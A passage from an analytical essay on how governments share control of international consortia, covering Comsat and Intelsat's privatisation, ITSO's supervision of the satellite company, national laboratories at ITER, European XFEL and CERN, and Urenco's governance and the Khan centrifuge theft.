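Under the statute's wording, immunity depends on whether the United States issued the instruction, so it makes no difference if the entity drafted it. This is sensible up to a point, because officials routinely sign letters that other people have drafted, and Comsat was expected to propose positions to the agencies under the 1966 procedure. But if officials sign whatever the company sends, it can obtain immunity by drafting its own instructions. It would also be hard to challenge the company for requesting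 them, because American antitrust law generally protects companies that ask officials for favourable action.

A possible example comes from the negotiations over the permanent treaty. The U.S. Delegation's *Privileges and Immunities* (1969) is a draft paper on the American position, dated 21 February and headed "COMSAT". It proposed an article requiring Intelsat's host country to conclude a headquarters agreement. The eventual Headquarters Agreement protected Comsat from PanAmSat's suit. The heading may mean that Comsat wrote the paper, or only that it received a copy. If Comsat wrote it, the company helped to design its own immunity, though the governments still had to negotiate and accept the result.

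A better test would also require the officials who issue an instruction to have made their own judgment about it. Courts would struggle to establish what an official was thinking, but a statute can require steps that leave evidence. Section 146 did this for the instruction on Intelsat's costs. The Secretary of State had to consult the Commerce Department and the chairman of the FCC before sending it, so a draft from Comsat would have been subject to review by the head of the agency that licensed its competitors.

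## Why did governments give up the satellite arrangement, and what control did they keep?

The ORBIT Act of March 2000, which narrowed Comsat's immunity, was mainly meant to turn Intelsat into an ordinary company. Private firms were by then willing to take the financial risk that governments had once had to share. By 1999 PanAmSat operated 19 satellites, as many as Intelsat, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's report on the Senate's version of the bill, *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999).

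### Satellites, cables and the Soviet Union

Some of Intelsat's rivals were regional bodies, such as Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Arab countries, that copied its structure and often had the same members. A telephone company with money in both Intelsat and Eutelsat had two investments to protect. Gleason said in his 1997 testimony that some people thought this overlap gave members more reason to discourage competition.

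Private satellites were a more serious threat. In 1984 the United States limited the ordinary telephone traffic they could carry, which pushed them into television and private business networks. The limit lasted until 1997.

By then, cables were taking the telephone business that the limit had protected. Gleason gave figures for three generations of North Atlantic cable, where "voice path" means the capacity for one telephone call.

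| Cable | Voice paths added | Cost per path |
|---|---|---|
| TAT-4 (1965) | 138 | $365,000 |
| TAT-8 (1988) | 37,800 | $3,600 |
| TAT-12/13 (in use by 1997) | 600,000 | about $1,000 |

The last two cables used optical fibre. American policy had made sure that carriers investing in cables also sent enough traffic through Intelsat, but the government ended that policy in 1988 and let the carriers choose. Satellites were still better for broadcasting to many places at once and for reaching remote areas.

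The end of the Cold War removed one of the original political reasons for creating Intelsat. Gleason told the senators that the United States had wanted it partly as a counterweight to Soviet strength in space. But the Soviet Union itself signed the operating agreement on 18 July 1991, according to the State Department's list of Parties, and Poland and Hungary joined soon afterwards. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because American officials argued for privatisation mainly on commercial grounds, and cheap cables would have hurt Intelsat even if the Cold War had continued.

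### Owners, customers and gatekeepers

Critics also objected to the Signatories themselves. A Signatory with a telephone monopoly at home could profit from Intelsat as an investor while keeping Intelsat's competitors out of its own market, an arrangement Gleason called a "closed circle".

He also summarised an April 1997 analysis by the economist Leonard Waverman, who argued that Intelsat's equal prices did little for ordinary callers because nothing obliged a monopoly to pass on a low wholesale rate. Many of the Signatories that supposedly benefited most had the highest retail prices for international calls. Waverman concluded that only competition reliably made calls affordable.

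Comsat had the exclusive right to sell Intelsat capacity to Americans, so the United States was poorly placed to complain about gatekeepers. Outside the United States, more than fifty customers were buying capacity directly from Intelsat by 1996. Britain had also proposed letting a country appoint several Signatories. The Assembly of Parties approved the proposal in 1995, but it was still awaiting ratification in 1997.

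Countries without cables worried instead that a private company might drop a small country or raise its charges if other routes were more profitable. By Waverman's count, 73 of Intelsat's 139 members, all developing countries and most of them in Africa, relied entirely on satellites for their links abroad. The treaty promised service to all areas of the world without discrimination, and developing countries generally understood this as a guarantee of a lifeline.

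Waverman did not really answer this with his argument about prices. Competition may lower the price of a call where several companies want the business, but the countries at risk might have no second supplier. He expected at most fifty such countries to remain by the end of the century, which would still have been a large part of the membership.

These 73 countries made up more than half of the members, so together they could have denied a two-thirds majority in the Assembly to any privatisation that gave them no protection. Most Signatories were still government-owned, but the largest investors were moving towards private ownership. By 1999, Signatories that were at least partly private or committed to becoming so held most of Intelsat's capital. This division helps to explain the eventual settlement, in which a company took over the satellites and a treaty body remained to protect the service.

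### How Congress used the American market

The United States could not order Intelsat to privatise. Comsat's share had fallen to 18 per cent by 1997, and the American government had one vote in the Assembly. The Senate Commerce Committee conceded that the country could "influence, but not control" the organisation. But Congress could control Intelsat's access to the American telecommunications market, which the committee considered the world's most lucrative.

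The Senate bill would have kept Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised on terms that favoured competition. If Intelsat did not do so by 1 January 2002, the United States would have withdrawn from the organisation.

The threat of withdrawal also put pressure on Comsat. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, pointed out that after a withdrawal Intelsat would repay Comsat's investment at book value, which was below its market value. This gave Comsat a financial reason to help the privatisation succeed. The bill also required Comsat to consult the government before voting on privatisation, to follow instructions, and to be an "aggressive advocate" of American policy.

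The committee wanted oral instructions to be valid too, because international negotiations could move too quickly for written ones. The final Act required instructions to be in writing only for Comsat to have immunity.

The ORBIT Act, as passed, used market access differently. It immediately let American customers buy capacity directly from Intelsat, which ended Comsat's exclusive position. It put pressure on Intelsat's future business instead, by barring Intelsat from offering newer services, such as television broadcast directly to homes, until it privatised. The Act set a privatisation deadline of 1 April 2001, after which the FCC had to consider whether the form of privatisation would harm competition in the United States. If it would, the FCC had to restrict or refuse applications to use Intelsat's satellites for anything beyond its core services.

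The Act also ended the role that Congress had created Comsat to perform. Once a privatisation met the Act's conditions, the government could not require any Signatory to represent the United States in Intelsat, Inmarsat or their successors.

Congress probably influenced the terms and timing more than the decision to privatise. In June 1999, nine months before the Act, the Congressional Budget Office reported that most observers expected Intelsat to privatise by 2002. Intelsat and Inmarsat had been studying ways to restructure since the mid-1990s.

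### From Signatories to shareholders

On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites, customer contracts and other operating assets to a new private company, registered first in Bermuda and later in Luxembourg. The Signatories received shares in the company in place of their investment shares.

Unlike a Signatory's investment share, a shareholder's stake did not have to match its traffic, and the shareholder could sell it to a buyer with no connection to its country. A government could also no longer control its country's vote on a new satellite by instructing a designated entity, because the board now answered to shareholders. Five years later the company bought its old rival PanAmSat.

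The treaty organisation continued as ITSO, which has 149 member states but no satellites of its own. It supervises the company through a contract called the Public Services Agreement. ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* lists the company's three duties under the contract: to maintain worldwide coverage and connections, to serve customers who depend on it as a lifeline, and to give access without discrimination. The company accepted these duties in return for the assets and the right to use the members' orbital positions.

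These positions matter because a synchronous satellite needs its own place above the equator and radio frequencies that will not interfere with its neighbours. The International Telecommunication Union records each position and its frequencies under a country's name. Intelsat's members had let it take priority over their own national systems, so they had a good claim to a say in what happened to its positions. They call the positions and frequencies their Common Heritage. But ITSO cannot license anyone to use them; the United States and Britain hold the registrations and license the company.

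Inmarsat had privatised in April 1999. The *Convention on the International Mobile Satellite Organization* gives Inmarsat's remaining treaty body, IMSO, the narrower task of overseeing satellite services for ships in distress. Any provider that the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, recognises for this work must sign a contract with IMSO, and the providers pay for the oversight. Each IMSO member state has one vote.

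### Lost orbital positions

ITSO's control over the Common Heritage had a gap from the start, because the treaty did not adequately cover what would happen if the company gave up a position or went bankrupt. In March 2007 the member states approved an amendment for cases where the company gave up the frequencies, used them in ways the treaty did not allow, or declared bankruptcy. In those cases, the United States and Britain could license the frequencies only to an operator that had signed its own public services agreement with ITSO.

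The amendment took nearly ten years to enter into force because two-thirds of the member states had to accept it. According to ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (C)(II)* (2018), the Director General told members in June 2015 that they had unexpectedly lost the frequencies at 178 degrees East. On 12 January 2017, four days before the amendment took effect, the United States asked to have the frequencies at 177 degrees East deleted. ITSO discovered the request during its usual monitoring. At 157 degrees East, Intelsat had sought temporary arrangements with other operators to keep the frequencies in use.

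The timing at 177 degrees East may have been a coincidence, but the government holding the registration could still give up a resource that the members considered theirs collectively. The amendment now restricts who can have an abandoned position, but it does not ensure that another operator will want it, and the rules for keeping a registration leave little time to find an operator that does. In 2022 the members were still complaining that Intelsat had not given them timely information about the positions.

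### A supervisor paid by the company it supervises

Money was a more immediate problem. A fund set up at privatisation paid for ITSO's first twelve years. From 2013 Intelsat had to pay, and its chief executive negotiated the amounts in good faith with ITSO's Director General. This worked until July 2019, when ITSO's annual funding was about $1.8 million. Intelsat then cut it drastically without ITSO's agreement.

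ITSO took Intelsat to arbitration over the money and over missing information about the company's performance. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy, which suspended the case, but by then the arbitration had used up ITSO's contingency fund. Some member states made voluntary contributions of about $111,000 to keep the organisation going, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026).

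In July 2025 Intelsat offered $999,000 for a year for which the Assembly had approved a budget of $1.355 million. ITSO described the negotiations as take-it-or-leave-it, and Intelsat then missed the first payment. Supervision was also seriously damaged, as ITSO reported that Intelsat had given it too little information in 2025 to assess whether the company had fully met its public service duties.

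SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg, bought Intelsat that month and has been more cooperative than the previous owner. In December it agreed to pay ITSO $1.2 million a year for three years. This is less than the approved budget and makes no allowance for inflation or refilling the contingency fund. It is also less than 0.05 per cent of the revenue SES expected for 2025, so the expense of supervision alone is unlikely to explain Intelsat's earlier refusals.

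### What the sale to SES tested

ITSO could not veto SES's purchase of Intelsat. It and two other interested parties submitted comments to the FCC, and ITSO asked for assurances that the change of owner would not weaken Intelsat's duties. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026) records that the FCC approved the sale in July 2025 after finding that the public service duties and the related licence conditions would continue unchanged.

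The American government obtained more for itself. American federal agencies reviewed the sale for risks to national security and law enforcement, and SES signed a national security agreement with the United States on 2 July. The agencies then told the FCC that they had no objection, provided the FCC made the agreement a condition of approval. ITSO was mainly trying to preserve old commitments, but the United States could ask for new ones because SES needed the licences.

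In 2008, at ITSO's request, the FCC changed Intelsat's licences so that nobody could count as the company's successor without accepting the Public Services Agreement. This condition worked when the company changed hands, but it depends on an American regulator continuing to enforce it.

The agreement is difficult to strengthen. According to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones al Acuerdo* (2026), any change needs the consent of SES, which has no pressing reason to reopen it. The Director General therefore recommended letting the new relationship develop first. That may be sensible while SES is cooperative, but ITSO will have little more power if SES later behaves as Intelsat did.

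Another bankruptcy could be worse, because American law can let a bankrupt company reject an "executory contract", broadly one under which both sides still have duties to perform. The agenda that ITSO (2025) prepared for its Assembly of 30 September to 2 October 2026 included a legal analysis of whether the agreement is such a contract. If a bankrupt SES could reject the agreement, the member states would have to rely on the amended treaty and the licence conditions to protect the service.

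### What competition did to government control

The satellite arrangement lasted as long as its members had no comparable way to get the service. Once the richer members had cables and private satellites, they had less reason to accept shared ownership and slow decisions. The poorer members still needed protection, but they depended on a company that could now do without their capital.

After that, governments had the most control where the company still needed something from them. The FCC could attach conditions to a licence, and Congress could restrict access to American customers. IMSO is in a stronger position than ITSO for a similar reason. A company that wants to provide recognised distress services has to accept oversight, and IMSO can divide its costs among several providers. But this kind of oversight works for a narrow safety service that shipping rules require, and it would be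 harder to impose on satellite communications in general.

ITSO's members had their best chance to secure its independence before 18 July 2001, while they still owned the satellites. They gave it twelve years of funding, although the duties they wanted to protect had no time limit. A fund of about $45 million, earning 4 per cent a year after inflation, could have paid it $1.8 million a year permanently. SES later agreed to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion (Communications Daily, *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions*, 2024).

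## How do national laboratories come to represent their countries in research consortia?

Research machines earn almost nothing, so governments have to pay for them, whereas a satellite company could invest in Intelsat and recover its money from callers. A national laboratory, which is a research laboratory that the government owns or mainly funds for public purposes, often knows more about research machines than any other organisation in its country.

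The role of national laboratories varies widely between international projects. At ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, they supply parts. At European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, some own shares and vote. At CERN, the particle physics organisation near Geneva, only governments vote.

### ITER: officials vote and agencies deliver

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006, Official Journal of the European Union) has seven Parties: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom (the European atomic energy community). Under Article 4 the Parties are the Members, so ITER has no separate operating agreement and no Signatories. Each Member sends up to four representatives to the Council.

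The Council needs unanimity to appoint the Director-General, set the total budget, change the cost-sharing or admit a new Member. On most other matters the Members seek consensus and, if that fails, use weighted voting, with weights that reflect their contributions. The United States pays about 9 per cent of the construction cost, so its weighted vote is small, but it can veto any decision that requires unanimity.

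Under Article 8(4) of the ITER Agreement, each Member provides its contributions through "an appropriate legal entity", called its Domestic Agency, which can be a national laboratory or part of one. Members may pay cash directly, but much of what they owe is equipment, which someone in the Member's territory must design, buy and ship. Each Member chooses its own agency. Euratom set up a new body in Barcelona, Fusion for Energy, while Japan uses a national research institute. The American agency is a project office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

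Like a designated entity, a Domestic Agency supplies the consortium, but it has no seat and no investment share. It also lacks the immunity that protected Comsat from PanAmSat's lawsuit. Article 12 gives immunity to the ITER Organization, its staff, and the Members' representatives, alternates, and experts, but does not mention Domestic Agencies.

Appointing an agency doesn't reduce the government's obligations either. Unlike Inmarsat's treaty, the ITER agreement makes the Members themselves responsible for the contributions, whoever delivers them. Under Article 11, the host may designate an entity to prepare the site but keeps all its own obligations. A Member must also license any new invention from its agency's work to the other Members, free of charge, for publicly sponsored fusion research.

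### From Congress to Oak Ridge to France

The American chain of command has five links.

1. Congress authorised participation in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and it votes the money each year. The Act also set terms for the negotiators. The United States was not to pay for cost overruns on other countries' components, for example.
2. The Department of Energy leads the American delegation to the Council and decides how much work the project office may do.
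3. The department pays UT-Battelle, a company formed by the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle, to run Oak Ridge under contract.
4. UT-Battelle's project office manages the American contribution and buys most of the equipment from industry. General Atomics, a Californian company, made the modules of the central solenoid, the large magnet in the middle of the reactor.
5. The ITER Organization checks the finished components against the agreed specifications and installs them.

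The project office answers to the department for its spending and to ITER's engineers for the quality of the parts. If the engineers want a more expensive design, the office can explain the request to the department but can't agree to it alone.

In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement took effect, Congress cut a $160 million request for the project to less than $11 million. The United States still owed the other Members its share, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory had no means of paying it and had to slow the work down. Leaving the project would not have cancelled the debt, because the agreement allows withdrawal only after ten years and a Party that withdraws still owes its contribution to construction.

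### European XFEL: laboratories as shareholders

European XFEL is closer to Intelsat, because it has a convention between governments and, beneath it, a second body in which entities chosen by those governments vote. That body is a limited liability company under German law. Under Article 1(2) of the convention, its shareholders are "appropriate bodies" that the governments designate by written notice. The convention and the company's articles are in the *Bekanntmachung des Übereinkommens über den Bau und Betrieb einer Europäischen Freie-Elektronen-Röntgenlaseranlage* (2014) in the Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's official gazette.

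The European XFEL company began in September 2009 with one shareholder, DESY, the accelerator laboratory in Hamburg. By the end of 2023 it had thirteen, according to its annual accounts, *Jahressabschluss EuXFEL 2023*. Poland had appointed a nuclear research centre as its shareholder, Britain and Sweden had appointed research funding bodies, and the Swiss state held its shares itself. France and Italy had two shareholders each.

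Unlike Intelsat, European XFEL lets a country appoint several entities. Its articles give these entities a shared delegation of at most two people and require them to vote together, so that they don't cancel out each other's votes.

Under Article 4(1), each government gives its shareholders grants to cover what they owe the company. The shareholders cannot receive any profit. A laboratory's voting strength therefore depends on how much its government was willing to spend on construction, not on the laboratory's own wealth or its use of the laser.

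The company has €25,000 of share capital, and each euro carries one vote. The articles set three thresholds.

| Decision | Share of capital needed | Limit on opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | 50% | Shareholders from no more than half the countries may vote against |
| Annual budget, directors, scientific programme, rules on access | 77% | The same |
| New shareholders, changes to the articles, the formula for sharing operating costs | 90% | No votes against |

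The negotiators may well have chosen the unusual threshold of 77 per cent so that no budget could pass without Russia. Russia pledged €250 million towards a facility whose construction cost was not to exceed €1,082 million, which is 23.1 per cent. The other countries would have had 76.9 per cent between them, just short of the threshold. The actual pledges came to only €1,036 million, which raised Russia's share above 24 per cent and secured its veto.

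Germany pledged €580 million, and DESY holds the majority of the shares. DESY also works with the company to build and operate the laser under a long-term agreement, so it votes on a budget that affects its own staff. Comsat was in a similar position when it managed Intelsat. DESY can't take a dividend from the company, but it still has an interest in how much accelerator work the company buys and on what terms.

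The convention has no clause like Inmarsat's on guidance and instructions, but it lets each government decide how its delegates are appointed and removed. A ministry could therefore have one of its own officials cast a laboratory's votes. The annual grants also give the ministry leverage. The company pays for much of the facility's operation from federal funds, according to its entry in Germany's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Öffentliche Finanzierung der Forschungseinrichtung* (2024).

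This arrangement can work before every parliament has approved it. According to the United Nations' *Convention concerning the construction and operation of a European X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2009), the governments applied the convention provisionally for nine years, until it took full effect in December 2018, by which time the laser was already running.

### What became of the Russian shareholder?

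Russia's shareholder in European XFEL is the Kurchatov Institute, a state nuclear research centre in Moscow. According to T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons*, European XFEL announced on 22 March 2022, less than a month after the invasion of Ukraine, that it was ending cooperation with Russian organisations and would take no new applications from them. One Russian researcher had discussed a planned experiment with the facility on 23 February, but his group never submitted the application.

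Later in 2022 a spokesman told Science|Business that collaboration was frozen but the company had made no decision on Russia's membership. The Kurchatov Institute was still a shareholder at the end of 2023, and a company press release on the German science news service idw lists Russia among the current partner states.

The articles explain much of this. The other shareholders can take a member's shares without its consent only if the member becomes insolvent, creditors seize the shares, or the member breaks its fundamental obligations to the company, for instance by falling more than three years behind with its contributions. A war started by the member's government is not one of these grounds. The member concerned has no vote on taking its shares, so Russia could not have used its veto to block such a decision.

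FAIR, an accelerator project at Darmstadt with a similar structure, faced the same problem with its Russian shareholder, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. According to FAIR, independent lawyers found no present justification under international or company law for excluding Rosatom. The European shareholders had already suspended cooperation on 17 March 2022, and FAIR's contracts with Russian organisations ended.

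The Kurchatov Institute may even have continued to vote at European XFEL when its scientists could not use the facility. Bernd Ebeling, European XFEL's head of press, told T-invariant that Russia had a 27 per cent share and that the company divided its operating costs partly by use from 2024. Because European Union sanctions kept out users from Russian institutions, Russia's contribution fell to about 17 per cent.

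Under the articles, a new formula for operating costs needs approval from shareholders holding 90 per cent of the capital. The other shareholders held only 73 per cent, so they could not have adopted one, or passed an annual budget, without Russian votes. If the Council followed its own rules, the Russian shareholder must have supported both, and it had a good reason to support a formula that cut its bill. This is an inference from the rules and the percentages rather than from any record of the votes.

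A government must give three years' notice to withdraw, and withdrawal can first take effect on 31 December 2026. Any government that had not given notice by the end of 2023 has to stay until the end of 2031.

Russia kept its seat and its work at ITER. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a Member, and an amendment to create one would need the approval of every Party, including Russia. European sanctions also contained an exception for ITER that predated the invasion, according to Science|Business. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia still had its role in September 2026.

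European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026) summarises the strong objections of Olena Lapenko of the DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank. She argues that ITER has become an exception to sanctions that benefits the aggressor. Russia supplies parts of the magnets and the vacuum vessel, and in return it gets access to advanced technology, some of which could have military uses. Because CERN broke with Russian state institutions, she argues, the obstacle elsewhere must be a lack of political will rather than the law.

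### CERN: a vote for each state

CERN's founding convention of 1953 has member states govern the organization and gives national laboratories no formal role. Each state sends up to two delegates to the Council and has one vote, regardless of its financial contribution, which is based on national income. By custom, one delegate is a government official and the other is a scientist. The scientist may well work at a national laboratory, but the vote belongs to the state. CERN employs its own staff to run the accelerators, and they may not take instructions from any government.

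In March 2022 the CERN Council's 23 member states suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaboration, according to Euronews' *Ukraine war* (2022). CERN ended access for scientists at Russian institutions on 30 November 2024.

The comparison with ITER is less damaging than Lapenko suggests. Russia was only an observer at CERN, with no vote or shares, so the members could act without its consent. At ITER and European XFEL, it was a founding Party and had paid for part of each machine.

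Political will also mattered. European XFEL's articles of association gave Russia strong rights as an investor, but the company still shut out Russian institutions in under a month. Time on the laser is allocated by scientific merit, and shareholders are not entitled to a fixed amount. Ebeling said the company therefore did not plan to compensate Russia. A research institute, rather than a ministry, held Russia's shares, but this did not protect Russian scientists from their government's dispute with its partners.

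The United States has never been a member of CERN, but its laboratories have done a great deal of work there. Two federal agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, signed a 1997 agreement promising $531 million towards the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors. Fermilab and Brookhaven, two of the department's laboratories, built magnets for the collider but did not sign the agreement.

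### Who can sign for an American laboratory?

Sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories are government-owned but run by a contractor, which may be a university, company or non-profit. Federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Oak Ridge's director therefore works for its contractor, UT-Battelle, and is not a government official.

A national laboratory is easier to control than Comsat was, because the Energy Department can rely on its contract with the laboratory's operator instead of a vague statute. The department approves the work, reviews the operator's performance every year and can choose another operator when the contract ends.

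A government laboratory run by a contractor is awkward to appoint as a shareholder because it is not a legal person. Oak Ridge, for example, is a government site, and its contractor, UT-Battelle, signs its contracts. DESY, by contrast, is a foundation that can own property in its own name. If the United States joined a company like European XFEL, it would have to put the shares in the name of the Department of Energy or the contractor. A contractor could later lose Oak Ridge to a competitor, so the government would need a rule for transferring the shares to the new contractor.

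Contractors sign agreements with foreign organisations. A laboratory can, for instance, share staff and equipment with a partner under a cooperative research and development agreement, or do paid work for a foreign customer. Both need the department's approval. These agreements bind the contractor but don't commit the United States under international law. Under the State Department's regulations, only states, their agencies and intergovernmental organisations can be parties to an international agreement.

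When the Energy Department itself wants to make such an agreement, other rules apply, starting with the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular. Under this procedure, an agency must get the State Department's authority before it negotiates or concludes an international agreement. Its request normally includes a draft text and an explanation of the legal basis and the cost. The State Department can authorise a class of similar agreements at once, which saves time on routine projects.

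In 1978, Congress gave the Secretary of State primary responsibility for coordinating and overseeing major science and technology agreements with foreign countries and international organisations (22 U.S.C. § 2656d). The Energy Department doesn't have the final say on whether a fusion agreement suits American foreign policy, though it may know far more about fusion.

To limit secrecy, the Case-Zablocki Act has since 1972 required the executive branch to send Congress its international agreements other than treaties, which need the Senate's consent. Until 2023 the deadline was sixty days after an agreement took effect. The State Department must now report every month to congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees, and publish most of the texts. The new rules also cover non-binding documents that could have a significant effect on foreign policy, so an agency can't avoid reporting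 an important arrangement by calling it a memorandum.

An ordinary research contract between a laboratory's contractor and a foreign institute probably falls outside the Act, so Congress may learn of the work only through the department's budget or by asking. That matters little for a shared experiment on magnets, but it would matter more if the contract settled something that governments normally negotiate.

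Without further authority from the government, a contractor-operated laboratory cannot:

- commit the United States to an international agreement;
- cast the American vote in an intergovernmental body;
- promise money that Congress has not appropriated or the department has not released;
- send controlled technology abroad without any licence it requires, even for a project the government supports;
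- take the United States out of a project, or keep it in one.

US federal procurement rules reserve the conduct of foreign relations for government officials. Laboratory scientists can still advise a delegation, and often do, because the officials may not be able to judge a technical proposal without them. A good adviser can have a lot of influence on how the officials vote.

Congress could pass a law giving a laboratory's contractor a seat in a consortium, as it did for Comsat in Inmarsat. The law would have to name the official who instructs the contractor and provide for a change of contractor. The three research consortia have operated without such a law because their rules let each government choose its representative.

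| | ITER | European XFEL | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes? | Government representatives, by unanimity or with weighted votes | Shareholders designated by governments, with one vote per euro of capital | Delegates of the member states, with one vote per state |
| Who pays? | The Members, in equipment, staff and cash | Governments, through grants to their shareholders | The member states, according to national income |
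| Who performs the work? | Domestic Agencies supply components; the ITER Organization assembles and runs the reactor | The company, together with DESY | CERN's own staff, with visiting scientists and equipment from national laboratories |
| Who can instruct? | Each government instructs its representatives and, under domestic law, its agency | Each government, as far as domestic law allows, instructs its shareholder; the Council instructs the company's managers | Each government instructs its delegates, but not CERN's staff |

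## How do governments share control of a sensitive technology through companies and agencies?

European XFEL's members could shut out Russian institutions because the laser stayed near Hamburg. Access to uranium enrichment technology is harder to withdraw, because a country that has learned to build gas centrifuges can make more of them at home. These machines spin uranium in gas form to raise the proportion of uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium in which 3 to 5 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent, and the same kind of centrifuge can produce both.

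In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together through a company, Urenco. The three governments reserved certain decisions for a committee of their own, whereas the United States had tried to control Comsat by instructing its vote.

### Three owners and three governments

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) contains the Treaty of Almelo. Under Article I, each signatory government or "commercial entities nominated by it" can take part on the basis of equal interest, whereas shares in Intelsat depended on use of the system.

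According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the shares through holding companies, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, hold the rest. When the Dutch holding company, UCN, began in 1969, the state owned 55 per cent and firms such as Shell, Philips and the engineering group VMF owned the rest. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), a written exchange between Dutch members of parliament and ministers, explains that the state had meant to reduce its stake. But private investors were wary of the politics of nuclear power, and by 1980 the state owned 98.5 per cent.

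The treaty also created a Joint Committee, in which each government has one representative and one vote. The committee does not run the company, but Article II reserves several decisions to it, including:

- questions about safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone has diverted uranium to weapons;
- the classification and protection of secrets;
- transfers of information, licences and exports of equipment or uranium outside the three countries;
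- the company's ownership and founding documents;
- the sites of major installations.

The committee can issue directives on these matters, and the company has a duty to carry them out.

All decisions must be unanimous, so any one government can block a sale. The same rule makes an approval hard to reverse. If Britain came to regret a sale, the committee could order Urenco to stop only if the other two governments agreed. Britain could still use its own export laws, but only for plants on its own territory. Any of the three governments can also keep a dispute out of arbitration by objecting on security grounds.

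### A sale to Brazil

Urenco had contracted to supply fuel from 1981 for two reactors in Brazil, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) reported in February that the Dutch parliament had demanded a new safeguards agreement before any delivery. The Dutch were particularly concerned that Brazil could extract plutonium from the spent fuel. The CIA expected Britain and West Germany to oppose further demands.

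Brazil had already agreed in January to store any such plutonium under international arrangements, according to Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*. In March a member of parliament asked Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, whether he would use his veto, and Benn replied that there was no need because the conditions were adequate (Hansard, 1978). In May, however, a Foreign Office minister was still describing "prolonged discussions" with the Dutch, German and Brazilian governments.

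The Netherlands and Brazil finally exchanged notes about the exports on 1 September. Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, prints the notes in *levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978). Under majority voting, Britain and West Germany could have approved the sale without waiting. The unanimity rule gave the Dutch parliament some influence over a contract that Urenco had already signed.

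### A plant in the United States

Building a plant abroad required more than permission to export, because Urenco had to send secret technology to a country outside the treaty. In June 1989 the companies involved signed a non-binding memorandum to build a plant for the American market. For about nine months while they settled the commercial terms, Urenco was to send only information of the lowest classification. The Joint Committee and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, protected this information through an exchange of letters.

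The four governments signed a fuller agreement in April 1990. Under its terms, the Joint Committee's chairman appointed one agency to deal with the American regulator for all three European governments (Tractatenblad, 1990). The Treaty of Washington followed in July 1992 (Tractatenblad, *vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van een installatie voor de verrijking van uranium*, 1992). It restricted the plant, its technology and its uranium to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The United States could pass the technology only to the other parties and could not lower its classification without European consent. These duties continue after the treaty ends, for as long as the technology or material remains under American control.

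The treaty restricted Urenco too. The company could receive secret data from the American plant only if it already knew the technical content. A specialist approved by the regulator had to check the data first, and the regulator's staff had to review what Urenco had received. Urenco could therefore have been refused the results of an unexpected experiment at a plant it had built with its own technology.

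The treaty took effect in February 1995, according to *establishment, construction and operation of a Uranium Enrichment installation* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Urenco first planned to build in Louisiana, then chose New Mexico. POWER's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* reports that construction began in 2006 and production in 2010. Production thus began twenty-one years after the memorandum, and the intergovernmental agreements took up less than six of those years.

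### The theft of the centrifuge designs

The Joint Committee can refuse a transfer only if someone proposes it. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked on centrifuges for UCN and belonged to VMF, one of UCN's shareholders. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping translate German designs for an advanced centrifuge. By most accounts, his security clearance did not cover such material.

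Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 and did not return to his job. He took centrifuge designs and details of the parts suppliers, and later led much of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

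Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. If he was right, the Netherlands put British and German secrets at risk at the request of a country outside the consortium.

Once West Germany shared its designs, their security depended on the staff of a Dutch subcontractor. The theft was also hard to notice, because copying a design leaves the original in place, as does copying the weights of an AI model (the numbers learned in training). Even with the drawings, Pakistan needed years of work and many parts from European suppliers to build a working plant, so export controls could have slowed it down.

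France joined the collaboration on more guarded terms. According to a bill before the French Assemblée nationale, the country's nuclear company, Areva, agreed with Urenco in November 2003 to share ownership of ETC, a business that would develop and make centrifuges for both. The governments then negotiated the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005 and printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). The treaty gave France a veto in a new four-member committee, which must approve any change in the control of ETC and any transfer of its technology outside the four countries.

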